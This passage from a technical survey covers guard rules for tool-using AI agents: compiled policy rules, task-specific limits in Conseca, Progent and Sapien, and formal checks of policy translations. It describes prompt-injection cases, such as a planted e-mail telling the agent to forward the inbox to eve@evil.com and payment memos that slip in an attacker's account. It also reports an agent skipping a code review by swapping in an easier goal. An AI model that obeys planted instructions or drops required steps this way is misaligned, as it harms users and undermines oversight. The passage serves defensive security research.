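The confirmation rule's refusal rate is high because a successful conversation can contain forbidden calls. The ungated agent often made a second change after only one "yes", and the test suite still passed the conversation. Replay also continues with the recorded conversation after a refusal, whereas a live agent would ask the customer again and retry. A high refusal rate is therefore a reason to look at the calls, but it doesn't prove the rule is wrong.

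The developers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review all 109 refusals that the replay had produced in successful airline and shop conversations. It classified 57 of the refused calls as permissible. In 48 of these, the disagreement was over whether one "yes" covers several changes. In six of the other nine, the conversation records supported the gate's refusal. The remaining three were cabin upgrades that the basic-economy rule had wrongly refused. The developers found a fourth such upgrade among the refusals that the model had classified as correct.

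Replay can also test rules only on actions the recorded agent took. No successful airline conversation contained a call to the tool that issues compensation certificates, so the replay did not test the confirmation rule for that tool. A company introducing an agent for the first time would have no recordings unless it first ran the agent on test data.

### Requirements that never become rules

This kind of replay can't reveal a missing rule, because a missing rule refuses no actions. The structural checks can't either, because they examine only the rules that exist. Measuring omissions requires an independent list of the actions the rules should have stopped.

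Wang and colleagues used dangerous scenarios for this purpose. In 2025, they had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules for a coding agent, a household robot and a self-driving car. The prompt described the agent and its tools and included three sample rules with their code. For the coding agent and the robot, it also included a tenth of the scenarios as examples, and the researchers tested the rules on the rest.

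| Agent | Scenarios | Rules | Dangerous cases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 750 | 25 | 87.26% |
| Household robot | 250 | 10 | 95.56% |
| Self-driving car | 8 | 6 | 62.5% (5 of 8) |

Wang and colleagues give confusing figures for the robot, with a "precision" of 95.56% and a "recall" of 70.96%. Precision normally means the share of blocked cases that were dangerous, and recall the share of dangerous cases that the rules blocked. By those definitions, the rules missed almost three in ten dangerous cases, as noted earlier. But Wang and colleagues also state that the rules stopped 95.56% of the dangerous cases, which would make that figure the recall.

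The precision and recall labels may have been swapped. Wang and colleagues introduce the second figure by noting that the test suite also contains harmless versions of the tasks, which are needed to calculate precision but not recall. If so, the rules missed about 4% of the dangers, and about 29% of what they blocked was harmless. The published numbers don't show which reading is correct, so neither deserves much confidence.

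The examples show both kinds of error. The rule about misplacing lighted candles didn't check whether the robot was holding a lighted candle, and the rule about heating things on the stove missed a kettle full of wine. On the other hand, the model translated a vague guideline about dangerous pouring into a ban on all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. The coding rules often recognized only the files named in the prompt's examples, so a rule meant to protect system configuration files would miss other, similar files.

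The model's rules for the car failed in three of the eight scenarios, two involving traffic lights and one involving speed, while hand-written rules succeeded in all eight. The law set a limit of 30 km/h in fog or rain, but the generated rule applied it only to the fast lane. The model's collision rule succeeded but was crude. It made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule kept a safe following distance.

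Much better models than o1 now exist. NOMOS, the more recent measurement, used a different method, comparing compiled rules with hand-written ones. It found gaps mainly in the shop's rules, including some beyond the missing refund and exchange rules. Of the 19 other violations that remained in the shop, 14 were violations of the confirmation requirement, almost all because the compiled rule left out the tool that changes a customer's address. The other five were violations of a requirement to look up the order first, for which the compiler had produced no rule.

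A requirement can have a rule and still be only partly enforced. Counting coverage by requirement would treat the confirmation clause as covered, even though the agent could change an address without asking. Coverage is more accurate when counted for each combination of requirement and tool.

These results can't show whether translation has improved since 2025, because Wang and colleagues counted dangerous scenarios, while NOMOS counted calls by one agent and used a fairly small model to write the rules. It is still unknown how often a current leading model omits a requirement from a long policy.

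### Rules that stop almost every change

A translator can avoid omissions by blocking too much. Mondl and colleagues judged their Cedar policies for the medical agent by how many recorded runs they would have blocked, and did not measure whether the agent could still do its job. The results are most striking for runs in which the agent tried to change a medical record:

| How the agent reached the records | Ordinary runs blocked | Manipulative runs blocked |
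|---|---|---|
| Direct database requests | 89 of 89 | 34 of 34 |
| Purpose-built tools | 79 of 84 | 33 of 33 |
| Purpose-built tools with Hong and colleagues' gate | 85 of 86 | 32 of 32 |

In the ordinary runs, where nobody was trying to manipulate the agent, the policies still blocked 94% to 100% of the runs that attempted a change. Across all six groups, only six of 358 runs got through, so the policies had almost the same effect as a complete ban on changes.

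The two rules that fired most often, on restating the patient's identity and on confirmation, may explain this. Both depend on a single flag in the session's record, which is true only if the agent has restated the patient's record number and date of birth and the user has confirmed in the latest turn. The agents may have skipped this step, in which case the rules correctly blocked them. But if nobody was available to answer, no agent could have satisfied the rules.

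Mondl and colleagues don't report how many runs contained a user reply that could have counted as confirmation. The six runs that got through suggest that the flag was sometimes true, unless those changes used a tool that the rules don't cover. The software may also have missed confirmations that users gave. Hong and colleagues built a tool that asks the user to reply "CONFIRM", and if the recordings store that reply as a tool result, software that looks for it in the user's turns won't find it. Counting the replies in the recordings would show which explanation is right.

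NOMOS had the same problem on AgentDojo, where the user gives one instruction and then says nothing more. Its first bank policy required a separate confirmation for a change, which no run could contain, so legitimate tasks failed. The revised policy required only that the user had asked for the change.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured the effect of missing approvals. They checked recordings of GPT-4o's AgentDojo runs against five general temporal rules, such as "no payment without an earlier approval". The recordings contain no approvals, so each rule amounted to a ban on a type of action. The rules fired on 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the runs without an attack. In the banking suite, where ordinary work consists largely of payments, they fired on 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the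 runs without an attack. Kekatos and colleagues note that a keyword list would have produced the same verdicts, and that a rule firing on a recording doesn't mean the task would have failed, since nobody ran the agent again.

Some of the medical runs that the Cedar policies blocked must have been successful by the test suite's standards. With Hong and colleagues' gate, GPT-5 completed 67% of the medical tasks. If Mondl and colleagues replayed those same runs, of which their policies blocked 55.7%, then simple arithmetic gives the minimum overlap:

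67% + 55.7% − 100% = 22.7%

More than a fifth of the tasks were scored as completed even though the Cedar policies would have blocked them. The agent may have broken the policy in those runs without losing marks, or the Cedar policies may block legitimate work, and the block rate would be the same in either case.

With the purpose-built tools and no gate, the policies blocked 94 of the 216 ordinary runs that only read data. One rule, which forbids any query for more than 50 records, fired 139 times across the whole replay. The policy document says only that the agent should retrieve what it needs. Mondl and colleagues chose the limit of 50 themselves, which they acknowledge in a code comment.

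Other rules are stricter than the requirements they came from. The policy requires the agent to ask whether a repeated entry is intentional, but the Cedar rule forbids repeated entries because the recordings contained no such confirmations. If a nurse measured the same temperature twice in one session, the gate would block the second entry. The requirement would still count as covered because it has a corresponding rule, even though that rule blocks something the policy allows.

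Two rules about priority, applied together, force the agent to leave the priority out of a routine request to another department. One forbids marking such a request as urgent unless the user has said that it is urgent. The other, which a model copied from Hong and colleagues' tool code, forbids every priority except "stat", the medical term for immediately. A search for contradictions wouldn't report this problem, because an urgent request can satisfy both rules.

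Another rule blocks every tool call if the last tool call produced an error. The published code doesn't show what resets the error flag. If only a new tool result can reset it, a single error would lock the agent out of all its tools for the rest of the session, as in the login deadlock. Replaying recorded sessions would not reveal this fault, because the recorded agent continues even where the rule would have blocked it.

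Showing that the rules are right would require recorded calls labelled as permitted or forbidden. Over-blocking would be measured by the share of permitted calls that the gate refuses, and under-blocking by the share of forbidden calls that it allows. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers switch off protections that get in the way too often.

### A repair that stopped the work

NOMOS found that fixing a faulty rule on AgentDojo's Slack suite improved security but made the agent nearly useless. The compiler had attached an old condition, which reads an argument called "recipient", to tools that lack that argument. In the AgentDojo version of the gate, a prohibition never applies if its argument is missing, so these rules blocked nothing. In the suites for travel and office work, the rule failed because the e-mail tool's argument is called "recipients".

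All 15 attacks that succeeded on Slack used a tool guarded by one of these rules, which had no effect. The repair replaced the rules with a broader condition that forbids the agent from writing to any target the user hasn't named.

| Slack suite | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 70.5% | 90.5% |
| Gate with the dead rules | 14.3% (15 of 105) | 57.1% |
| Gate after the repair | 0% (0 of 105) | 14.3% |

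The two gated versions differ only in this repair, so comparing them isolates its effect. A second run of the ordinary tasks with the repaired rules again gave 14.3%. Part of the earlier completion rate had evidently depended on rules that didn't work, so judging by completed tasks alone would have favored the faulty version.

The repaired rule blocks so much because users here, as elsewhere in AgentDojo, often want the agent to act on something it finds while reading. A user might ask for a summary of an article that a colleague posted, which requires the agent to open a link that the user never typed. An attacker who plants a link in a message wants the agent to do the same thing. The user named neither link, and no adjustment to the rule can separate the two cases.

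A different rule might help. The gate could accept targets that already appear in the workspace's records, such as existing channels and members, though the developers haven't tested whether attackers could exploit this. It could also ask the user about each unnamed target instead of refusing the call, but AgentDojo couldn't measure the benefit because its users can't answer.

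## Deriving limits from a single user request

A general-purpose assistant might be asked to summarize an inbox and later to refund a friend. The refund requires the payment tool, but any payment made during the summary would be a mistake or a theft. A standing rule that forbids payments would block the refund, while one that permits them would also allow them during the summary, so the limits have to depend on the task.

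Few users would write formal rules for every request, so a language model writes them. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The user types a request.
2. A model reads the request and the tool descriptions, and writes the limits.
3. The agent starts work and reads e-mails, web pages and files, some of which an attacker may have tampered with.
4. The gate checks each tool call against the limits.

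The order matters because instructions hidden in an e-mail can take over the agent in step 3. By then the limits already exist, written by a model that never received the e-mail. The procedure assumes that the user's request can be trusted. If a user asks the agent to delete the wrong file, the limits will permit it.

### Conseca: limits fixed at the start

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents an early system of this kind, Conseca. Besides the request and the tool documentation, the model receives facts the developer has chosen to trust. In the prototype, an agent that works on a Linux computer, these were the user's name, the date, e-mail addresses and categories, and file and folder names. The model did not see the contents of files or e-mails.

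For each tool, the model writes whether the agent may use it, a text pattern for its arguments, and a reason in plain language. When a user called Alice asked the agent to "get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent", the limits included these:

| Tool | Allowed | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Send e-mail | Yes | Sender contains "alice", recipient is at work.com, subject contains "urgent" |
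| Delete e-mail | No | |

The stated reason for the first row is that the recipient must be on the list of work addresses, but the pattern doesn't check that list. Conseca relies on an expert to notice such mismatches. The subject condition is also weaker than it looks, because the agent writes the subject line and can put "urgent" in any e-mail.

Trusting more facts makes the limits more precise but gives attackers more places to insert instructions. If the model is given the company's e-mail addresses, it can allow e-mail to one team instead of to everyone. But an e-mail address or the name of a file that someone else sent can be long enough to contain instructions.

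Conseca's limits never change during a task. Tsai and Bagdasarian ran 20 file and e-mail tasks five times each with Gemini 1.5 Pro. On average, the agent completed 14 tasks without a gate, 12 with Conseca, 12.2 under a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none under a fixed policy that banned every change.

The security test of Conseca used a single planted e-mail, which contained an instruction to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a gate, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort e-mail into categories. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent e-mails. One planted e-mail is weak evidence, but the exception is informative because the user's request itself authorized the agent to follow instructions in the inbox.

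*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Conseca for assuming that the model writing the limits is safe. It also describes an attack in which a hijacked agent predicts the limits and splits a harmful action into calls that each look harmless. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca checks each call separately. It could therefore approve enough e-mails, one at a time, to flood someone's inbox.

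According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google now uses Conseca's design in its platform for business agents. This appears to be the service described earlier, in which a model judges each call. Conseca uses ordinary code to judge calls, so the commercial version is less predictable.

### "Pay the bill, like last month"

Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that limits written in advance work poorly when the right action depends on data the agent has yet to read. In AgentDojo's banking suite, for example, the request "pay the bill, like last month" doesn't name the recipient. The account number is in the customer's transaction history, which the model writing the limits is not supposed to read.

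If the model allows payments to any account, the agent can finish the task, but it can also pay an attacker whose instructions it encounters while working.

Alternatively, a model could read the history and fill in the account number, but outsiders can influence the history. Anyone who sends the customer a cent can choose the text that accompanies the payment, and that text could include an instruction to permit a different account.

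The system could also ask the customer to confirm the recipient. This is the safest choice if the customer checks the recipient before confirming, but it interrupts someone who expected the agent to handle the bill alone. Many people also wouldn't recognize their electricity company's account number.

A standing rule can help, such as the recipient rule for the bank in *NOMOS*. The gate also reads the history, but only to compare account numbers, so instructions hidden there can't change the rule. However, the rule still allows payments to earlier recipients, and if the history includes incoming payments, an attacker could also become an allowed recipient by sending the customer a cent.

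### Progent: limits that change during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a model revise the limits as the agent learns more. Progent starts from the request and the tool list and produces a list of "allow" and "forbid" rules, each for one tool, with conditions on the arguments. Like Cedar, it is default-deny, and its "forbid" rules take precedence. A company can add fixed rules, and the limits for a task can't permit anything that those rules forbid.

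In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out the actions in an e-mail from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week". The limits change as follows:

| What has just been read | Proposed change to the limits | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Allow a search for that e-mail | Starting limits |
| The to-do list, which asks for a summary of recent e-mails on the user's Slack | Allow reading e-mails, looking up the user's Slack name and posting a message | Widening |
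| The user's Slack name, "alice" | Allow messages only to "alice" | Narrowing |
| Recent e-mails, one of which says to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com | No change, or allow sending e-mail | None, or widening |

Both proposals to add tools follow from text that a tool returned. One adds the tools the agent needs after reading the to-do list, and the other adds a tool the attacker wants after the agent has read the recent e-mails. No formal property separates the useful proposal from the harmful one. If the attacker's text deceives the model, the model adds the permission the attacker needs, and the gate then correctly enforces the new limits.

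Progent therefore treats narrowing and widening differently. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that the limits P allow. A change from P to P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the old limits already allowed every call that the new ones allow. Any other change counts as a widening, including one that removes a permission and adds a different one. An SMT solver decides this for each tool by searching for arguments that P′ allows and P does not. If no such arguments exist, Progent applies the change automatically. If some do, the change needs approval. The developer can have Progent approve all widenings, deny them all, approve them only for certain tools, or ask a person.

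Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink or stay the same:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this "monotonic confinement". It holds even if an attacker controls the model that proposes the changes. As a further precaution, a model first uses only the request and the tool call to decide whether a change might be needed. The result of the call, which may contain an attack, goes to a model only if the answer is yes.

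The guarantee limits how much the agent may do, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining permissions are right. Suppose the starting limits for the bill allow a payment to any account. Text planted in the transaction history could cause the model to restrict the recipient to an attacker's account. The solver would accept this change without anyone's approval, since the old limits already allowed payments to that account. The gate would then permit the payment to the attacker and block the correct one.

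### Progent's results, and a rerun

When GPT-4o both acted as the agent and wrote the limits, 39.9% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Shi and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about Progent and planted text telling the model to permit more tools. The attack success rate rose only slightly.

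These tests approved every widening automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's verdicts therefore had no effect on the main results, and the low figures show that GPT-4o usually wrote sensible limits. When the starting limits stayed fixed throughout the task, 2.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded. Denying every widening gave the lowest attack success rate among the automatic settings.

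When a person reviewed the starting limits and every change that widened them, no attacks succeeded. That test assumed a careful reviewer who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients, so it doesn't show what a typical user would approve. The reviewer's workload would be modest because only 6% of changes widened the limits. That share may be low partly because the AgentDojo tests used a fixed rule that allowed common read-only tools for every task.

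The developers of *NOMOS* reran Progent's public code on the banking suite and got weaker results:

| | Shi and colleagues | Rerun in *NOMOS* |
|---|---|---|
| Model for agent and limits | GPT-4o | Gemma 4 26B |
| AgentDojo suites | All four | Banking only |
| Successful attacks without Progent | 39.9% | 46.5% |
| Successful attacks with Progent | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed without Progent | 79.4% | 79.2% |
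| Ordinary tasks completed with Progent | 76.3% | 62.5% |

The two columns differ in both model and tasks, so they can't show which caused the gap. Another limitation is that a competing system's developers did the rerun, although they report changing only the connection to the model and the banking task data, which they matched to their own tests. With only 16 ordinary tasks, the loss of 16.7 percentage points has a wide error range, from about 4 to 31 points.

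Sixteen of 288 attacks succeeded. Nine occurred during the request "pay the bill, like last month", three during a request to pay a bill stored in a file, and four during refund requests where the recipient had to come from the transaction history. None of these requests names the recipient's account, so even a perfect model couldn't have put the right account number into the starting limits.

The agent completed more ordinary tasks under the bank's standing rules (70.8%) than with Progent, but the difference could be due to chance. When an attack was present, the agent completed 52.1% of the user's tasks with Progent, 64.9% without any gate and 67.4% with the standing rules. In this rerun, Progent's limits stopped most attacks but also prevented some of the work the user had asked for.

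### Sapien: limits that refer to earlier calls

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, try to solve the problem of the missing recipient with limits that refer to data the agent hasn't read yet. The team includes both creators of Conseca. As in Conseca, a model reads the request and the tool documentation before the agent starts. It then writes a pattern for the whole sequence of tool calls. For the bill, the pattern could be:

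```
get_transactions@past . send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(paid_last_month))
```

The dot means "and then", and "@past" stores the result of the first call under the name "past". The model also writes "paid_last_month", a short Python function that checks whether the stored history contains a payment last month to the proposed recipient. The account number comes from untrusted data, but the function was fixed beforehand, so instructions hidden in the history can't alter the function.

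Software turns the pattern into an automaton, a set of states connected by permitted calls. This one has three states:

| State | Permitted call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Read the transaction history | History read |
| History read | Pay someone whom the customer paid last month | Paid |
| Paid | None | |

The automaton blocks a second payment. A Conseca or Progent rule that allowed the first payment would also allow the second, because those rules don't count earlier calls.

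Patterns can also allow a choice between calls, repeated calls, or work on two jobs in any order. This can make a call ambiguous. If the user wants an invoice forwarded and a question from Bob answered, an e-mail search could belong to either job. The gate keeps both possibilities, each with its own stored results, until a later call rules one out.

The pattern for the bill is still loose, because it accepts anyone the customer paid last month. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request produces vague limits. If an inbox has messages from two people called Bob, "reply to Bob" permits a reply to either, and one of them may be an attacker.

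Some properties are too hard for ordinary code to check, such as whether an e-mail is a faithful summary of a document. The pattern can check these with a yes-or-no question to a language model. The question can only add a restriction, so if an attacker tricks that model into answering "yes", the agent still has to send the e-mail to the right person at the right point in the sequence.

Other requests, such as "do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob", rely on a document to specify the whole task. The first pattern permits only a visit to that page and leaves a gap for the actions that follow. After the visit, a model reads the page and fills the gap with limits for the tasks on it.

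This widens the limits based on outside text, a kind of change that Progent would normally require approval for. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has let the page's text determine the decision, as if it were part of the request. An attacker who could edit the list wouldn't need to trick a model, because they could just add a task. The argument is convincing for a private list but much weaker for a shared document or a page where strangers can comment.

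Sapien's restrictions slightly reduced the number of tasks completed. On AgentDojo, the agent completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than without a gate, depending on the model. On a 20-task sample of Toolathlon, four models together completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it. Most of the losses came from wrong guesses about data. For example, one pattern required the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database contained "London Luxury".

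The delay is a bigger drawback. Writing the limits took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task. The average task took 66 to 144 seconds with a gate, compared with 12 to 62 seconds without one. On the longer Toolathlon tasks, total time rose from 548 to 679 seconds, about 24%.

### Assuming that the attacker controls the agent

Most security tests plant instructions and count how often the agent carries them out. A low count may mean that the limits are good or that the model ignored the instructions. In Shi and colleagues' tests, for example, only 6.8% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 when it had no defence.

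Tiffany and colleagues remove the agent's own resistance from the test by assuming that an attacker has already taken full control. Let L(P) be the set of call sequences that the limits P permit. The limits rule out an attack with goal g if

no sequence in L(P) achieves g

A single permitted sequence that achieves the goal counts as a successful attack, even if no real agent would ever follow it. The researchers checked each combination of a user task and an attacker's goal in these steps:

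1. If the limits never permit a tool that the goal requires, the attack fails.
2. AgentDojo supplies a known sequence for each attack. If the limits permit that sequence, the attack succeeds.
3. Gemini 3.8 Flash receives the limits and the goal, and searches for a permitted sequence. If it finds one, the attack succeeds.
4. The researchers decide the remaining cases by hand.

They also assume that every yes-or-no question to a model gets the answer the attacker wants. If an attacker could influence the text used to fill a gap, the filled gap counts as permitting every tool call.

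For comparison, a model wrote a plain list of permitted tools for each task. The table gives the share of attacks that the limits ruled out.

| Test | List of tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7% to 86.8% | 93.2% to 95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon sample, 40 attacks, four models | 22.5% to 35.0% | 62.5% to 85.0% |

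Toolathlon is harder because the researchers chose goals that an attacker can reach by misusing the tools and data the user's task needs. If the task is to summarize interview feedback in a file, the attacker might want a rejected candidate to appear as a "strong hire". The agent needs to write that file, so banning the file-writing tool would also stop the user's task.

On both test suites, more than 80% of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out depended on the meaning of text, which ordinary code can't judge. Most of these involved the content of files, messages or the agent's final answer. One AgentDojo goal accounted for 36% of the successful attacks on that suite. It only requires the agent to output a particular sentence, so no check on tool calls could stop it.

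The 5% to 7% of AgentDojo attacks that remain possible under Sapien can't be compared with Progent's 1.0%, because Progent's figure counts attacks that a real agent carried out. Tiffany and colleagues didn't run Progent in their test. The list of tools they compared Sapien with is simpler than Conseca, which also restricts arguments, so the table probably overstates Sapien's advantage over earlier systems.

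### When an agent sets its own subgoals

On a long task, an agent breaks the work into subgoals, changes its plan and may hand parts to other agents. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how these steps can change the task even if every call uses a permitted tool.

In one example, an agent has to find out why a software release failed. It may select unreviewed code for testing, record a review, and direct customers' traffic to the selected code, but it may not send customers to unreviewed code. The agent replaces its goal with an easier one, "production responds", and skips the review. Selecting the code and directing traffic to it are each permitted, but together they send customers to unreviewed code.

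Zhu and Wang start from a structured contract that the user, or a trusted service, has approved. It states the required results, forbidden conditions, permitted resources, outstanding duties, time limits and allowed sequences of actions. Before the agent adopts a subgoal, it must submit it in the same form. A program checks that the new plan permits nothing beyond the current one and keeps every outstanding duty. This check applies the idea behind Progent's narrowing test to whole plans. In the example, the program rejects the easier goal before the agent can redirect any traffic.

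If the program can't reach a decision, it doesn't allow the change. If the rules or relevant facts have changed since the agent made its plan, the agent needs new authorization. The agent's written explanation of a subgoal does not affect the decision.

Zhu and Wang tested 48 cases in which the agent drifted from its task and 48 matching cases in which it didn't. Their system prevented every forbidden result and completed all 48 legitimate tasks. A rival check that used the full history of actions allowed every action in 11 of the drifted cases. The violations in those 11 cases involved resources, outdated information or the merging of separate subgoals. The result is encouraging, but Zhu and Wang built the cases for a small, fully specified world, and they leave the translation of a user's request into a contract to other work.

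### Records that the user approves

A contract of this kind can also resolve the bill example if the user approves a record that names the recipient. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signed credential that a user issues to an agent, which identifies them both and states what the agent may do. A travel site could verify the signature and enforce a spending limit without needing the user's card details to be in the agent's prompt. A user could issue separate credentials for work and private tasks, so that a website can refuse an action that mixes the two.

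Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first published in September 2025, applies a similar idea to purchases and calls the signed records "mandates". In the first version, an intent mandate covers a purchase that the agent may make while the user is away. Its formal fields can list permitted merchants and product codes, require that the purchase be refundable, and set an expiry time. A gate can compare these fields with a proposed purchase. The description of what the user wants, such as "comfortable red running shoes", is free text, so a person or a model has to judge whether a product matches it.

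A cart mandate instead records the exact items and price. A program can check every detail, but the user can approve it only after the agent has found the items. For the bill, the agent would look up last month's payment and fill in an equivalent record with the recipient's account, the amount and the date. The user would approve the record, and the gate would allow only the payment it describes.

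A signature proves that the user approved the record, but not that the user understood it. South and colleagues want to translate permissions that people state in ordinary language into access rules, so the user may sign a faulty translation. Showing the user the formal fields in plain words would help if ordinary code generates the wording. If a model wrote it, the user might approve something different from what the gate enforces.

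### Does this bring the model's unreliability back?

Hong and colleagues object to model-written rules, and a similar objection is that using one model to restrict another is circular. Tiffany and colleagues reply that the model writing the limits reads no untrusted text, so an attacker can't reach it. This model also does one well-defined job, whereas the agent works through many steps and can drift or improvise.

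This addresses the risk of attack well, but the model can still misread an honest request. The worst-case test gives some evidence of how often that matters. Across the four models, Sapien failed to rule out about 223 of 3,796 AgentDojo attacks. In about four of these, the model could have written tighter limits in Sapien's notation. On Toolathlon, such mistakes left roughly 5% to 6% of attacks possible.

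Some of the mistakes were simple. One set of limits checked which scheduled payment the agent was changing but not the new recipient. Another contained a misspelled argument name, which left the real argument unrestricted. Comparing the limits with the tool schemas, as in *NOMOS*, would have caught the misspelling. Other limits named the correct folder but not the exact file.

These figures are low enough to weaken Hong and colleagues' objection for clear requests and strong models. But they count only looseness that one of the chosen attacks could exploit, and they don't show whether a model would write the same limits if given the same request twice. Limits can also be unreliable because they are too tight. On AgentDojo, Sapien blocked at least one call in 20 of 388 runs, and 11 of those 20 runs failed. The rerun of Progent with a smaller model lost far more ordinary work.

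The objection is strongest for requests such as "handle my inbox", where even a perfect model would have to guess what the user wants. Tiffany and colleagues suggest detecting such requests and asking the user for details before writing the limits, but they haven't built this yet.

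## Checking that a formal rule says what was meant

A translated rule can name real tools, pass every structural check and still enforce something other than the policy. Suppose a shop's policy is "refunds above $50 require approval", and a model turns it into a rule that checks the amount of each refund. If the manager meant the total refunded to a customer, an agent can pay out $80 in two refunds of $40 without approval. Replay wouldn't flag the rule, because it checks for calls that a rule wrongly refuses, not calls that it wrongly allows.

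### The agreement criterion

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a standard for a correct translation. The text N and the formal policy P must reach the same decision about every action in every state that can occur:

N(s, a) = P(s, a) for every reachable state s and every tool call a

N and P each either allow or block a call. If P blocks a call that N allows, the gate over-blocks. In the opposite case, it under-blocks.

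Nobody can run this check directly, because the left side has no fixed value when a sentence has more than one reading. For the second $40 refund, N is "allow" on one reading and "block" on the other, and no proof can settle which one the manager meant. A person or a model can judge which reading was meant, but the check is then only as reliable as that judgment.

In a toy world, a formal statement of what was meant can already exist. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) gave models puzzles about stacking blocks and searching a house for a coin. In one set-up, the model translated the puzzle into a formal language, a solver derived a plan, and a simulator with hand-written rules tested it. Adding a one-sentence constraint, such as having to move the yellow block immediately after the red one, roughly halved performance. The researchers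 could measure this because people had already written each constraint formally, but a shop that had a formal version of its policy wouldn't need a translation.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three ways to relax the criterion and treats each as an open research problem. A company could agree on definitions before translating, such as who counts as having approved a refund. It could restrict how people write policies, such as by requiring every money limit to state whether it applies per refund, per order or per customer. It could also accept some disagreement between N and P and try to bound it. But a bound on how often they disagree would do little to protect the shop, since a customer who discovers the gap can keep asking for $40.

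### Two readings of one sentence

Let x be the refund that the agent proposes, t the total already refunded to the same customer, and "approved" the condition that someone has approved this refund. The two readings are:

```
Per refund:      x > 50      →  approved
Running total:   t + x > 50  →  approved
```

The gate allows a refund if the formula is true. To find a case that separates the readings, a program asks an SMT solver for values that make one formula true and the other false. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for such solvers, the question is:

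```
(declare-const t Int)
(declare-const x Int)
(declare-const approved Bool)
(define-fun per_refund () Bool (=> (> x 50) approved))
(define-fun running_total () Bool (=> (> (+ t x) 50) approved))
(assert (and (> x 0) (>= t 0)))
(assert (distinct per_refund running_total))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The solver finds such values, for example t = 40, x = 40 and no approval. The per-refund formula allows this refund because 40 is not above 50, but the running-total formula blocks it because the total, 80, is above 50.

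A solver may return any example that fits, including an unhelpful one such as a $1 refund after $1,000 in earlier refunds. Adding the condition t = x limits the search to two equal refunds of $26 to $50 each. The example should also be reachable. Two $40 refunds are reachable because both formulas allow the first one.

The program can then ask for a refund that the per-refund formula blocks and the running-total formula allows. That would need x above 50 and t + x at most 50, which is impossible because t can't be negative. The running-total rule is therefore strictly tighter, and the two readings disagree exactly when

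x ≤ 50 ∧ t + x > 50 ∧ ¬approved

This formula is precise, but a shop manager shouldn't have to read it. It is better to ask the manager about the example: "A customer has received a $40 refund without approval. The agent is about to refund the same customer another $40. Does someone have to approve the second refund?"

If the answer is no, the per-refund formula is right. If it is yes, the manager still has to say what goes into the total, such as all refunds on one order or all refunds in one month. Each possibility gives another formula, and the solver can find a case for it in the same way. If nobody answers, the running-total formula is safer because it blocks every refund that should be blocked on either reading, though it will annoy customers if the manager meant each refund separately.

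In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) automate questions of this kind for computer programs. Their tool, Socrates, groups candidate programs that behave similarly and shows the user a few descriptions of behaviour to choose from, each corresponding to a precondition and a postcondition. They prefer this to having users label examples, which is often error-prone, and report that Socrates identifies the intended program more reliably than existing methods. For the refund rule, the choices could be "each refund", "all refunds on an order" and "all refunds to a customer".

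An older tool, *nl2spec* (2023), helps users find ambiguous words by having a language model link each part of a temporal formula to the part of the sentence it came from. In the refund rule, it would link x to "refunds", the word on which the two readings differ.

### What a solver can find in one policy

Finding a separating case requires two formulas. With only one specification, a solver can still look for rules that can't be doing anything useful. Let B₁ and B₂ be the conditions under which two rules block a call, and let D be the known facts about the tool, such as that refunds are positive:

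```
Rule 1 never applies:         D ∧ B₁           has no solution
Rule 1 is redundant:          D ∧ B₁ ∧ ¬B₂     has no solution
Together they block it all:   D ∧ ¬B₁ ∧ ¬B₂    has no solution
```

A rule about refunds above $500 never applies if the tool can't pay more than $200. If a specification contains both refund formulas, the solver reports the per-refund formula as redundant, which should prompt someone to ask why both are there. If one rule sends all refunds to gift cards and another forbids gift cards, together they block every refund.

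Conflicts between a general rule and its exceptions are harder to find. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, found one in the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. They describe Automated Reasoning checks, an AWS service that translates a policy into solver formulas and then checks a chatbot's answers against them. The policy begins by denying refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. Later it lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to let on board. The service translated these passages into two separate rules:

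```
operated ∧ ¬travelled  →  ¬refund
denied_boarding        →  refund
```

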